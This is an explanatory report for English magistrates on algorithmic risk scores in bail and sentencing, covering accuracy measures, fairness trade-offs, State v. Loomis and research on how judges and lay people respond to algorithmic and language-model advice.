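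The scores alone still don't determine what a judge should do. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula combines them with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). A more tolerant county could make the opposite recommendation for a defendant with the same scores. So a judge who rejects the recommendation may accept the prediction and disagree only about how much risk is acceptable.

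Courts may use the Public Safety Assessment only for adults whom the police have arrested and booked into jail and whose cases are still open, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022). A score made for bail is a poor guide to sentencing, because it estimates what someone will do while waiting for trial, not over the years after a conviction.

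### Which scores reach English magistrates

English magistrates rarely need to interpret a score at a bail hearing. HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) gives courts factual reports to help with bail decisions, and its *Probation Court Services Policy Framework* (2026) states that these are not risk assessments or recommendations. The reports do include a probation officer's view on bail if the defendant is already under supervision, and a score may have influenced that view.

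Risk scores are routine at sentence. The probation service wrote 99,009 pre-sentence reports in 2024, and the Sentencing Academy's *Pre-Sentence Reports* puts the magistrates' courts' share at 83%, or about 82,000. For years the main tools behind these reports were the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) and the Offender Assessment System (OASys). According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom* (2025), OGRS uses a person's age, gender, current offence and criminal record, including how quickly the offences built up, to estimate their chance of reoffending within two years.

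OASys also covers circumstances that can change. The campaign group Statewatch explains in *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* that two OASys predictors combine the OGRS score with staff members' answers about matters such as housing, work, drug use and attitudes. Suppose a man who has stolen from a shop has eight earlier convictions, all from years when he used heroin, and has now been in treatment for nine months. OGRS counts the convictions but not the treatment. An OASys predictor can take account of the treatment, but only through a staff member's score for his drug use.

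HMPPS's *Probation Court Services Policy Framework* (2025) had a section on completing OGRS, but the 2026 edition instead requires an All Reoffending Predictor (ARP) and a Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor (CSRP) for every pre-sentence report. The new predictors seem to have replaced the older scores, although officers still record their assessments in OASys. Magistrates shouldn't assume that accuracy figures for the old tools apply to the new ones.

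The bench may not see the score. The framework requires the report to analyse the likelihood of reoffending "based on actuarial predictors and professional assessment", but an officer could do this in a sentence without giving a figure. A bench that reads "he presents a high likelihood of reoffending" should therefore ask whether "high" is based on a score.

The report will also rate the risk of serious harm as low, medium, high or very high. The officer makes this judgement separately, after considering the scores, the defendant's circumstances and how soon any harm might happen. The man who stole from the shop could be very likely to steal again and still pose a low risk of serious harm. Magistrates who confuse the two risks might send a persistent thief to prison to protect the public from violence he is unlikely to commit.

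When a risk score is high, the bench has reason to expect a fuller explanation in the pre-sentence report, but may not get one. Inspectors who sampled 802 reports from 2018–19 found that reports on people with a high likelihood of reoffending were less often analytical and personal enough than reports on others (*The quality of pre-sentence information and advice provided to courts*, 2020). Two-thirds of the sample were oral reports, which leave officers less time to gather information.

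Risk assessments also affect what happens after sentencing. Under changes planned for 1 October 2026, courts will no longer set a maximum number of rehabilitation days in new community orders. Probation officers will decide how much activity each person does, based partly on assessed risk, as the chief probation officer explains in a letter to a charity (Thornden-Edwards (2026), in *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026 and associated changes to probation practice*). Even if a score made little difference to the magistrates' sentence, it could still lead probation officers to require more activity.

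### False positives, false negatives and accuracy

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 would reoffend. It flags 65% of those 200 as high risk and leaves 70% of the other 800 unflagged.

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 240 | 370 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 560 | 630 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 240 people the tool flags who would not reoffend are false positives. The 70 it misses are false negatives. Of the 370 people with a flag, only 130 (35%) would reoffend, so a magistrate who assumed that every flagged defendant would reoffend would be wrong about nearly two in three of them. The flag is still informative, because only 11% of the people without one would reoffend.

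The tool is right about 690 of the 1,000 defendants, but a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 800. A court therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim that its product is "69% accurate". Researchers mostly use two other measures.

A risk tool is well calibrated if the rates it predicts match the actual rates. For example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of reoffending do reoffend. But a tool can be perfectly calibrated without helping a court tell defendants apart. This would happen if it gave each of 1,000 defendants a 20% chance and 200 of them reoffended.

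AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a tool distinguishes people who reoffend from people who don't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.70 doesn't mean that the tool is right about 70% of defendants or that a flagged person has a 70% chance of reoffending. The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, since a tool could rank people well while making every probability twice as high as it should be.

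Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compile results from three earlier reviews:

| Tools reviewed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six tools for pretrial decisions, including the PSA | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine tools for sentencing, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| The same nine tools, studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Nine tools in an older review of 68 studies, average for any offending | 0.66 |
| The same older review, average for violent offending | 0.72 |
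| The same older review, average for sexual offending | 0.74 |

Most of these tools do better than chance, but they still rank many pairs of people in the wrong order. The very wide range of accuracy figures for sentencing narrows without small studies, so a court should be wary of a high figure based on a few hundred cases.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out several limits in this research. Studies usually count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, although many crimes go undetected and police look harder for crime in some places than others. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome because the court itself records them. Few studies report calibration. Courts also can't observe what people in custody would have done if released, so studies may test a tool mainly on defendants whom judges already considered safer. The evidence is overwhelmingly American and too weak to show which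 tool is best or how well one would work elsewhere.

The word "AI" may also mislead magistrates about how these tools work. Most tools in use rely on older statistical methods, and the review found only one real example of more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Tests of whether newer methods predict reoffending better have had mixed results, perhaps because a handful of facts about age and criminal record don't contain many complicated patterns.

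### The same flag in two groups

Now suppose the tool assesses another group of 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 would reoffend, with the same error rates. It flags 65% of the 300 (195 people) and wrongly flags 30% of the other 700 (210 people). Of the 405 people flagged, 195 (48%) would reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 200 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Share of reoffenders the tool misses | 35% | 35% |
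| Share of others it wrongly flags | 30% | 30% |
| People flagged | 370 | 405 |
| Flagged people who would reoffend | 130 (35%) | 195 (48%) |

The tool makes its mistakes at the same rate in both groups, so by that standard it is fair. Yet a flag means about a one in three chance of reoffending in the first group and almost one in two in the second. The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of the whole group that would reoffend. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of reoffenders the tool flags and *f* the share of others it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person would reoffend is:

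*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *s* and *f* fixed, the answer has to rise as *b* rises.

A court could use a higher cut-off for the first group so that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. A tool of this quality might then flag 67 of the 200 people in the first group who would reoffend and 72 of the 800 who would not. Of these 139 flags, 48% would be right, the same share as in the second group. But the error rates would now differ. A person who would not reoffend would have a 9% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 30% chance in the second.

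When groups have different base rates, no adjustment can give an imperfect tool both equal error rates and flags that mean the same thing for each group. If a supplier claims that its tool is fair to all ethnic groups, a court should therefore ask which kind of fairness the supplier tested. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a review of 11 studies found pretrial tools generally comparable across ethnic groups, though three studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. The review mainly examined whether scores had the same meaning across groups, and comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

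The base rates may be wrong. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, more of its residents' offences will lead to arrests, and a tool trained on arrests will rate those residents as more likely to reoffend. In that case, the 48% in the second group partly reflects heavier policing.

In a 2015 official study cited by the Blavatnik School of Government, England's OASys predictors were worse for Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white offenders at distinguishing those who would reoffend from those who wouldn't. They also worked less well for men than for women, and for younger people than for older ones. A young Black man's score therefore deserved more caution than the same score for an older white woman.

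### The cut-off is the court's decision

A lower cut-off correctly flags more people who would reoffend, but also wrongly flags more who would not. The table shows what might happen to the first 1,000 defendants at three cut-offs. In this hypothetical example, the scores of people who would and wouldn't reoffend follow two overlapping bell curves, with an AUC of about 0.74, near the top of the range for real tools.

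| Cut-off | Reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 67 | 133 | 72 |
| Middle | 130 | 70 | 240 |
| Low | 170 | 30 | 440 |

Moving from the middle to the low cut-off catches 40 more people who would reoffend but wrongly flags 200 others, which is five for each extra reoffender. Statistics cannot show whether this is justified. It probably is if a flag leads to a text message reminding the defendant of the court date. If a flag leads to custody, five people could lose their jobs or homes to prevent one further offence, which may be a shop theft. Some people would accept that to prevent serious violence, and others would not.

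The court or lawmakers, who answer publicly for the decision, should choose what probability counts as "high", and the threshold may need to differ between offences. In practice, a designer or official has usually set it before the magistrates see the case. If the report gives the probability as well as the label, such as "35%, which we class as high", the magistrates can still decide that 35% isn't enough to justify custody. With only the label, they have to rely on someone else's view of how much risk is acceptable.

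### The warnings in State v. Loomis

The best-known court ruling on risk scores concerns a professional judge in Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

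Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores properly because the company kept its formula secret. He also objected that the scores described a group rather than him, and that the tool took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report. But under the ruling, a court may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision.

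The ruling also required any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to carry warnings. Those about accuracy were that:

- the company had refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk
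- someone must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.

In one of those studies, the news organisation ProPublica analysed about 10,000 defendants in Florida and found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white ones. The company that developed COMPAS disputed this.

The warnings are accurate, but they may not make a judge any more sceptical, because they raise doubts about the score without indicating how far to discount it. A judge who reads that "some studies" have "raised questions" still has a bar chart showing high risk and no better number to use instead. If the same paragraph appears in every report, judges will probably soon stop reading it.

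Loomis's case supports this criticism. His report carried a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still used the scores to argue for a sentence, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, which may be true but can't be checked. One case can't show how judges generally respond to warnings, and judges often depart from the scores they are given.

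In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required a judge who considers a risk tool to put a meaningful process of reasoning about it on the record. This would probably do more than a standard warning, because an appeal court can examine a judge's reasons but can't tell how carefully the judge read the warning. Lay magistrates could do the same in a couple of sentences, by stating what the score was, what it left out and whether it affected the sentence they imposed.

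### Questions for the author of the report

An officer who gives an oral report is in the courtroom to answer questions. If the report is in writing, the magistrates may have to ask the probation officer on duty or send their questions through the legal adviser. In the case of the man who stole from the shop, they could ask:

1. *What does this score predict, and over what period?* A high chance of any new offence within two years might mean another theft. It is a much weaker reason for custody than the same chance of serious violence.

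2. *Which facts went into it, and has he seen them?* He may notice that one of the eight convictions belongs to somebody else. Answers about his attitudes or drug use are a staff member's opinion, and he should be able to challenge those too.

3. *Out of 100 people with this score, how many reoffended?* The officer should also give the figure for everyone the tool assesses. If 48 out of 100 people with his score reoffended, compared with 30 overall, his risk is above average, but he is still slightly more likely than not to stay out of trouble.

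4. *Where does "high" begin, and who decided that?* If he is just above the line, the label makes him look more different from someone just below it than he is.

5. *When did anyone last test the tool, and did they test it on people like him?* The Ministry of Justice has rechecked its older predictors, and it also investigated why the one for sexual offences had become less accurate. An officer may not know the answer, but the probation service should be able to find it. Until it does, the bench has less reason to rely on small differences between scores.

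6. *What do you know about him that the score doesn't include?* The nine months of treatment may be the most important fact in the case. If the predictor has already taken the treatment into account, the magistrates should be careful not to count it twice.

7. *Would you propose the same sentence without the score?* If the officer would, the magistrates can concentrate on her other reasons. If she wouldn't, they should get answers to the first six questions before they follow her proposal.

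## What judges and lay people do when an algorithm advises them

Magistrates who have questioned a score still have to decide how much weight to give it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often confuse: how accurately a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better with its advice. A tool might predict reoffending better than chance but worse than an experienced judge. Even if it predicts better than the judge, it might change nothing because the judge ignores it, or do harm because the judge follows it in the wrong cases. Human oversight is useful only if people who have the advice decide well, and research on whether they do is still at an early stage.

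### Can an algorithm predict better than a judge?

Comparing a tool's predictions with a judge's is hard because nobody can see what jailed defendants would have done if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Researchers could assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and record, but the judge may have jailed him because he made a threat in court that the data don't include. A judge's decision can also depend on more than her prediction. She may send a man to prison because his offence was serious, even if she expects him never to offend again.

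Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem when they estimated how far a model could cut jailing in New York. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges released more people than others. The lenient judges' cases therefore show how people behave when they are released but a stricter judge would have jailed them. The researchers also chose bail decisions, in which the law let judges consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

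According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the New York judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, tending to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model that merely imitated the judges did better at reducing crime than they did, presumably because it copied their usual pattern without their day-to-day lapses. In a 2024 analysis of the same data, Rambachan estimated that at least a fifth of the judges systematically misjudged risk.

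There is plenty of room for improvement, but no judge saw the model's advice, so nobody knows whether it would have corrected these mistakes.

Language models may also be less responsive to sympathy than judges are. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment previously run with professional judges and students. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The students had responded in much the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Attempts to prompt the model into judging more like a person failed. Some people will see the model's indifference to sympathy as an advantage. But people value lay benches partly for their attention to the individual, and a suggestion from such a model would probably encourage a bench to focus more on the rule and less on the person. The experiment can't show how much a bench would be influenced.

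### The bail trial in Dane County

The best evidence on judges who receive advice comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor bail tool, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the study as the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in a working criminal court.

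A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and court staff calculated the PSA for every one. The judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. It showed the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers could add facts about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return. Judges who saw the recommendation could ignore it.

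The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year, about 40% of the total. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give for each kind of recommendation show that the advice had a small effect. The effect doesn't appear in the overall totals, since the judge granted a signature bond in 705 cases in each group.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
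| Tool recommended cash bail and the judge imposed it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Tool recommended a signature bond and the judge granted it | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |

With the printout, the judge imposed cash bail somewhat more often when the tool recommended it and somewhat less often when it didn't. Overall, the judge imposed cash bail about as often as without the printout.

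The table also shows why a high rate of agreement is poor evidence of influence. The judge reached the recommended result in 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation, because the decision and the recommendation were based on many of the same facts. Only the extra six percentage points of agreement when the judge saw the recommendation can be attributed to it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges with the printout followed it 70% of the time, but that figure matches the cases in which the judge didn't have it.

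Those extra six points brought no measurable improvement in the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as a mistake when the judge set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. They couldn't observe what people with cash bail would otherwise have done. But because cases were randomly assigned, the groups with and without the printout contained about the same share of people who would misbehave on a signature bond. If more people with signature bonds misbehaved in one group, the judge must have given cash bail to fewer of the people in that group who would misbehave without it. The judge made about as many mistakes with the printout as without it, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They found no significant difference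 for men or women, or for white or non-white defendants.

If advice changes only about six decisions in 100, even excellent advice can't prevent many mistakes.

### The tool and a chatbot without the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had decided each case automatically. No case in the trial was decided that way, so they could calculate only a range for each result. Even so, the tool alone would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants. The tool didn't reliably identify more of the people who went on to misbehave.

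Whether the judge does better than the tool depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. For new violent crime, the judge is better even if one unnecessary cash bail counts only about a third as much as one missed offender. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.6 times as much as a missed absconder. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. For some groups, such as women, the judge was not clearly better at any of these weightings either, for missed court dates or for new crime in general.

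The researchers then gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and told it to act as a judge in Dane County. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall. A newer model might do better. A fairer test would also include the police officer's account and what the lawyers said, which the judge had to go on.

The trial also doesn't show that the judge's overrides were wise. In cases where the tool recommended cash bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the advice helped the judge choose the right ones to override. The best rule they could find was to show the printout only for defendants with fairly high scores on both scales and a flag for violence. That would have prevented about one mistake per 100 cases.

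Imai and colleagues also report, tentatively, that the printout seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the researchers' analysis classed as risky. The data included only 400 women, and comparing enough subgroups will produce some differences by chance. A court that introduced such a tool should watch for this pattern but not assume it will occur.

The trial's main weakness is that the same judge decided cases in both groups. This keeps differences between judges from affecting the comparison, but the trial can't show how other judges would respond. A judge who sees the printout in half of all cases may also learn what the tool tends to recommend and apply that knowledge in the other half, which would make the two groups look more alike. Imai and colleagues tested whether one case influenced another and found evidence against it, though slow learning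 over a year would be hard to detect. Their results are also interim.

### Who benefits when a judge overrides

Virginia introduced a risk tool at sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence weakened over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert people from prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been imprisoned, but reoffending would have risen slightly. For this estimate, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This assumption is doubtful if judges imprisoned some people because of facts the score didn't include.

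An offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether the Virginia judges would depart from the tool's advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool implied, while Black offenders got longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think racial bias may explain this. Unrecorded differences between cases might account for part of it, but a court that saw such a pattern in its own records should look for an explanation.

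Two older studies of Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions, are consistent with these findings. Stevenson reported in 2018 that the law led to only a small increase in releases and that judges gradually returned to their earlier habits. Albright found in 2019 that judges set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Neither study had a randomised comparison. In a 2020 experiment with hypothetical cases, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan found that risk information made judges less likely to imprison a better-off defendant and more likely to imprison a poorer one. Hypothetical cases leave out the hearing, so the effect in a courtroom could be larger or smaller.

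Overriding an algorithm can also improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that some of the 62 bail judges they studied did better than an algorithm's recommendations. To find out why, they searched the case reports for facts the algorithm didn't use, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people from out of state, although living out of state was a weak predictor of misconduct.

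Both groups of judges used information that the algorithm lacked, as supporters of human oversight want them to, but this helped only when the information was relevant to the risk. The finding comes from 62 judges, and the researchers inferred what the judges paid attention to from patterns in their decisions. Still, it suggests that it may be more useful for magistrates to ask which fact is making them disagree with the tool, and why that fact should matter, than to ask whether they feel free to disagree.

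### How large the effects have been

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. They rely partly on a 2019 review by Viljoen and others of 22 studies, most of which compared the same place before and after it adopted a tool, or places with and without one. On average, the odds of incarceration with a tool were 0.63 times the odds without one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, which seems too dismissive. If half of all defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, the share in jail would fall from 50% to 39%.

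The quality of the studies is a better reason for caution. Viljoen and her colleagues judged that more than half had a serious risk of bias. A county that buys a risk tool to reduce its jail population will often change other policies at the same time, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate. The randomised trial, which avoids that problem, found no overall effect. In a 2024 review of 21 articles, Lawson and others found little evidence that tools affected ethnic groups differently, but they also found few good studies.

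"Modest" reasonably summarizes what happened when American judges received scores from fairly simple tools. It doesn't cover tools that judges trust more or that a court requires them to follow. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also chose their studies through targeted rather than exhaustive searches, and acknowledge that they may have missed some.

### Pakistani judges and a language model

The studies so far concern scores, whereas *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the first large field experiment with generative AI in a national court system. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts to three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built for the country's trial courts, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law. The third got only the general training.

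The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that 2.26 million cases were waiting in Pakistan at the end of 2024, and that judges there had basic technology and no support staff. Only about a quarter of the judges had ever used a language model. JudgeGPT, the AI assistant, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and searches a database of about 129,000 documents. This lets it draw on Pakistani material when it answers, which addresses one weakness of public chatbots.

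Judges who had the specific training were more likely to start using the assistant, used it more and kept using it for longer. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that generative AI can make courts more productive, but the gains may depend on training that directs judges towards the tasks the tool does well.

The trial's result is useful to any court planning to give lay members a tool after an hour's talk on AI. It isn't yet evidence of good oversight, because a judge who uses an AI assistant every day may be checking all of its answers or none of them. The judges in the trial were also professionals with no staff, who had more to gain from an assistant than magistrates with a legal adviser beside them.

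### How magistrates decide without a tool

A court needs to know how magistrates decide without a score before it can know what a score would change. Dhami has done the most relevant work. In an experiment she published with Ayton in 2001, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. Under such a rule, one fact can settle the decision, however many others point the other way. For example, a participant might refuse bail whenever the prosecution opposes it, without considering the defendant's job or family.

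Dhami found the same pattern in 2003 in real decisions from two British courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the people she studied judges, but lay magistrates make most bail decisions in England, so this is probably the closest available evidence on ordinary magistrates at work. A rule can predict decisions without describing how people think. Magistrates may discuss six factors and still reach the decision that two of those factors would predict. The study is more than 20 years old. Simple rules sometimes work well, and the study can't show whether this one led to bad decisions.

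In a 1975 American study, Ebbesen and Konecni found that judges claimed to weigh many factors when they set bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Courts that adopt a risk score would be adding it to hearings where someone already recommends an outcome, and the score might matter mainly when it differs from that recommendation.

### Lay people in experiments

Dressel and Farid's 2018 experiment is often cited as proof that ordinary people can predict reoffending as well as an algorithm. They recruited participants online, gave them short descriptions of defendants and asked who would reoffend. The participants did surprisingly well compared with COMPAS, the commercial tool in the *Loomis* case.

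Immediate feedback probably made the participants more accurate. They found out after each prediction whether they were right, so they could learn from one case to the next. In experiments without this feedback, by Biswas and others and by Lin and others in 2020, people were considerably less accurate. Magistrates don't get immediate feedback either. By the time a defendant misses court, the magistrates who released him may have heard dozens of other cases, and they may not be told that he didn't appear.

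The descriptions also helped, because they contained only a few relevant facts, always in the same order. A real bench has to find those facts among police statements, a victim's account and whatever the defendant's lawyer emphasises. Goel and others make this criticism of laboratory comparisons in general.

In experiments, advice from an algorithm influences people slightly. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing the machine's. This figure could understate the influence, since people have no reason to change when the machine already agrees with them. If they agreed with it in 70 cases out of 100, for instance, seven changes would be almost a quarter of the disagreements.

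In another 2019 experiment, by Green and Chen, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. They evidently rejected some good advice. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants but affected the two groups differently when the risk was high.

### Forty-eight people and a parole tool

The newest experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a warning about bias makes people fairer. In it, 48 Americans with no legal expertise decided whether to grant or refuse parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart that supposedly showed how biased the AI was against an ethnic group.

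The researchers simulated the AI's advice by making half the recommendations right and half wrong, and they generated the charts from random numbers. This gave them control over what participants saw, but it also meant that neither the advice nor the chart could help anyone identify who would reoffend. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

The main reported result is that the charts made people fairer, but differences in the number of decisions could alone explain it. For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between accuracy for Black and for white candidates, and did the same for men and women. Both gaps shrank a great deal. But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice, and 32 with advice and a chart. An unbiased person who judges four Black and four white candidates will often get three of one group right and two of the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16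 candidates in each group, chance gaps tend to be smaller.

The last column below gives the average gap that chance alone would produce for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| Advice | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
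| Advice and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

The gaps that Daish and colleagues report are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at almost the same rate as chance gaps would. The figures in the table suggest that the different numbers of decisions distorted the results, although the researchers had concluded otherwise from a simulation they ran beforehand. The experiment provides little evidence that the charts reduced bias, or that the participants were biased to begin with.

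A second result has a similar problem. The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% without advice to 63% with the chart. But half of the candidates in the data went on to reoffend, and if people judge 60% of such a group correctly, at least 55% of all their refusals taken together must be correct. The 45% is probably an average of participants' individual percentages, including those of participants who refused parole only once or twice, or never.

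Daish and colleagues don't emphasise their more informative result, which is that participants agreed with the plain recommendations 59% of the time. Since the researchers had balanced the recommendations, a person who ignored them would have agreed about 50% of the time. The participants behaved roughly as if they had blindly followed worthless advice in 18 cases out of 100 and decided for themselves in the rest. With the chart, agreement was 57%, and this two-point drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

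The participants couldn't have known that the machine's advice was worthless, and it was reasonable to follow a hint when they had only a name, a photograph and a short criminal record. But the result shows that lay people can give some weight to such advice, and that this chart didn't clearly stop them. Participants identified the amount of bias the chart showed only 65% of the time, and they rated the system as harder to use with the chart.

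### Ignoring advice and deferring to it

Some of these findings seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers are measuring different problems, all of which can occur in the same court. Judges reject a lot of advice, which suggests independence, while lay people lean towards advice that is no better than a coin toss.

| Problem | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Under-use | People reject advice that is better than their own judgement | Green and Chen's participants did worse than the algorithm alone |
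| Over-reliance | People accept advice that is wrong or adds nothing | Daish and colleagues' participants leaned towards recommendations that were right half the time |
| Uneven override | People reject advice more readily for some defendants than for others | Virginia judges departed from the tool in ways that went with longer sentences for Black offenders |

The rate at which a bench overrides a tool doesn't show whether it is exercising good independent judgment. Suppose a tool recommends custody for ten defendants with the same score, and the bench releases five of them, an override rate of 50%. The five it releases all have jobs and settled homes, and the five it detains live in hostels. If jobs and homes predict whether people come back to court, the bench has added something useful. If they don't, it has overridden the tool only for people who resemble the magistrates.

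Rejecting a tool's advice isn't always under-use. In Dane County the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, so mostly ignoring it did not make the judge's decisions worse. The judge also didn't override it mainly out of caution. Of the 232 decisions that went against the tool's recommendation, 162 were more lenient. This is some evidence against the common fear that a judge will never dare to release someone a computer has rated dangerous.

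Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that the evidence should calm fears of automation bias in courts. Their argument is reasonable for experienced judges using risk scores. A judge who has held thousands of bail hearings forms her own opinion before she looks at the score, and she can compare the two. The argument doesn't extend to transcripts or summaries. A magistrate who reads in a summary that a father took an alcohol course usually has no opinion of her own on whether he did, so she can't make the same comparison.

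Confidence probably also affects how much people rely on an algorithm's advice. They have more reason to rely on it when they feel unsure than when they feel sure of the answer, but neither feeling reliably indicates whether the advice is right. Research on automation bias in other fields has found that workload and individual ways of thinking also affect how people respond, so a bench may treat advice differently at the end of a long list of cases than at the start.

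### What carries over to lay magistrates

None of these studies gave lay magistrates a risk score and compared their decisions with those of magistrates without one, so any estimate of how much a score would influence an English bench is a guess.

The warning about agreement rates also applies to lay magistrates, because the arithmetic is the same whoever is judging. A court that finds its magistrates agree with a tool 76% of the time learns little until it knows how often they would have made the same decisions without it. The finding that extra information helps some judges and misleads others probably applies too. Lay magistrates are supposed to bring knowledge that isn't in the data, but they can misjudge which parts of it matter, as the bail judges did with out-of-state addresses.

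The size of the effect in Dane County cannot be used to predict the effect on lay magistrates. The Dane County figure comes from one professional judge with long lists of similar cases, who changed about six decisions in 100. A magistrate who sits 13 days a year has less experience to weigh against a score and might follow it more often. She might also follow it less often if she joined the bench because she believes that people are more than their records. Only a trial of the tool with lay magistrates could show which happens.

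The online experiments are a doubtful guide for different reasons. Like lay magistrates, the participants had no legal qualification, but they worked alone, had no training in bail or sentencing, and knew that nobody would go to prison because of their answers. Magistrates have colleagues, a legal adviser and a real defendant, which should make them more careful than participants paid £11.54 an hour to assess imaginary parole cases, though nobody has measured by how much. The experiments may come closest to the single justice procedure, in which a magistrate decides alone on the papers.

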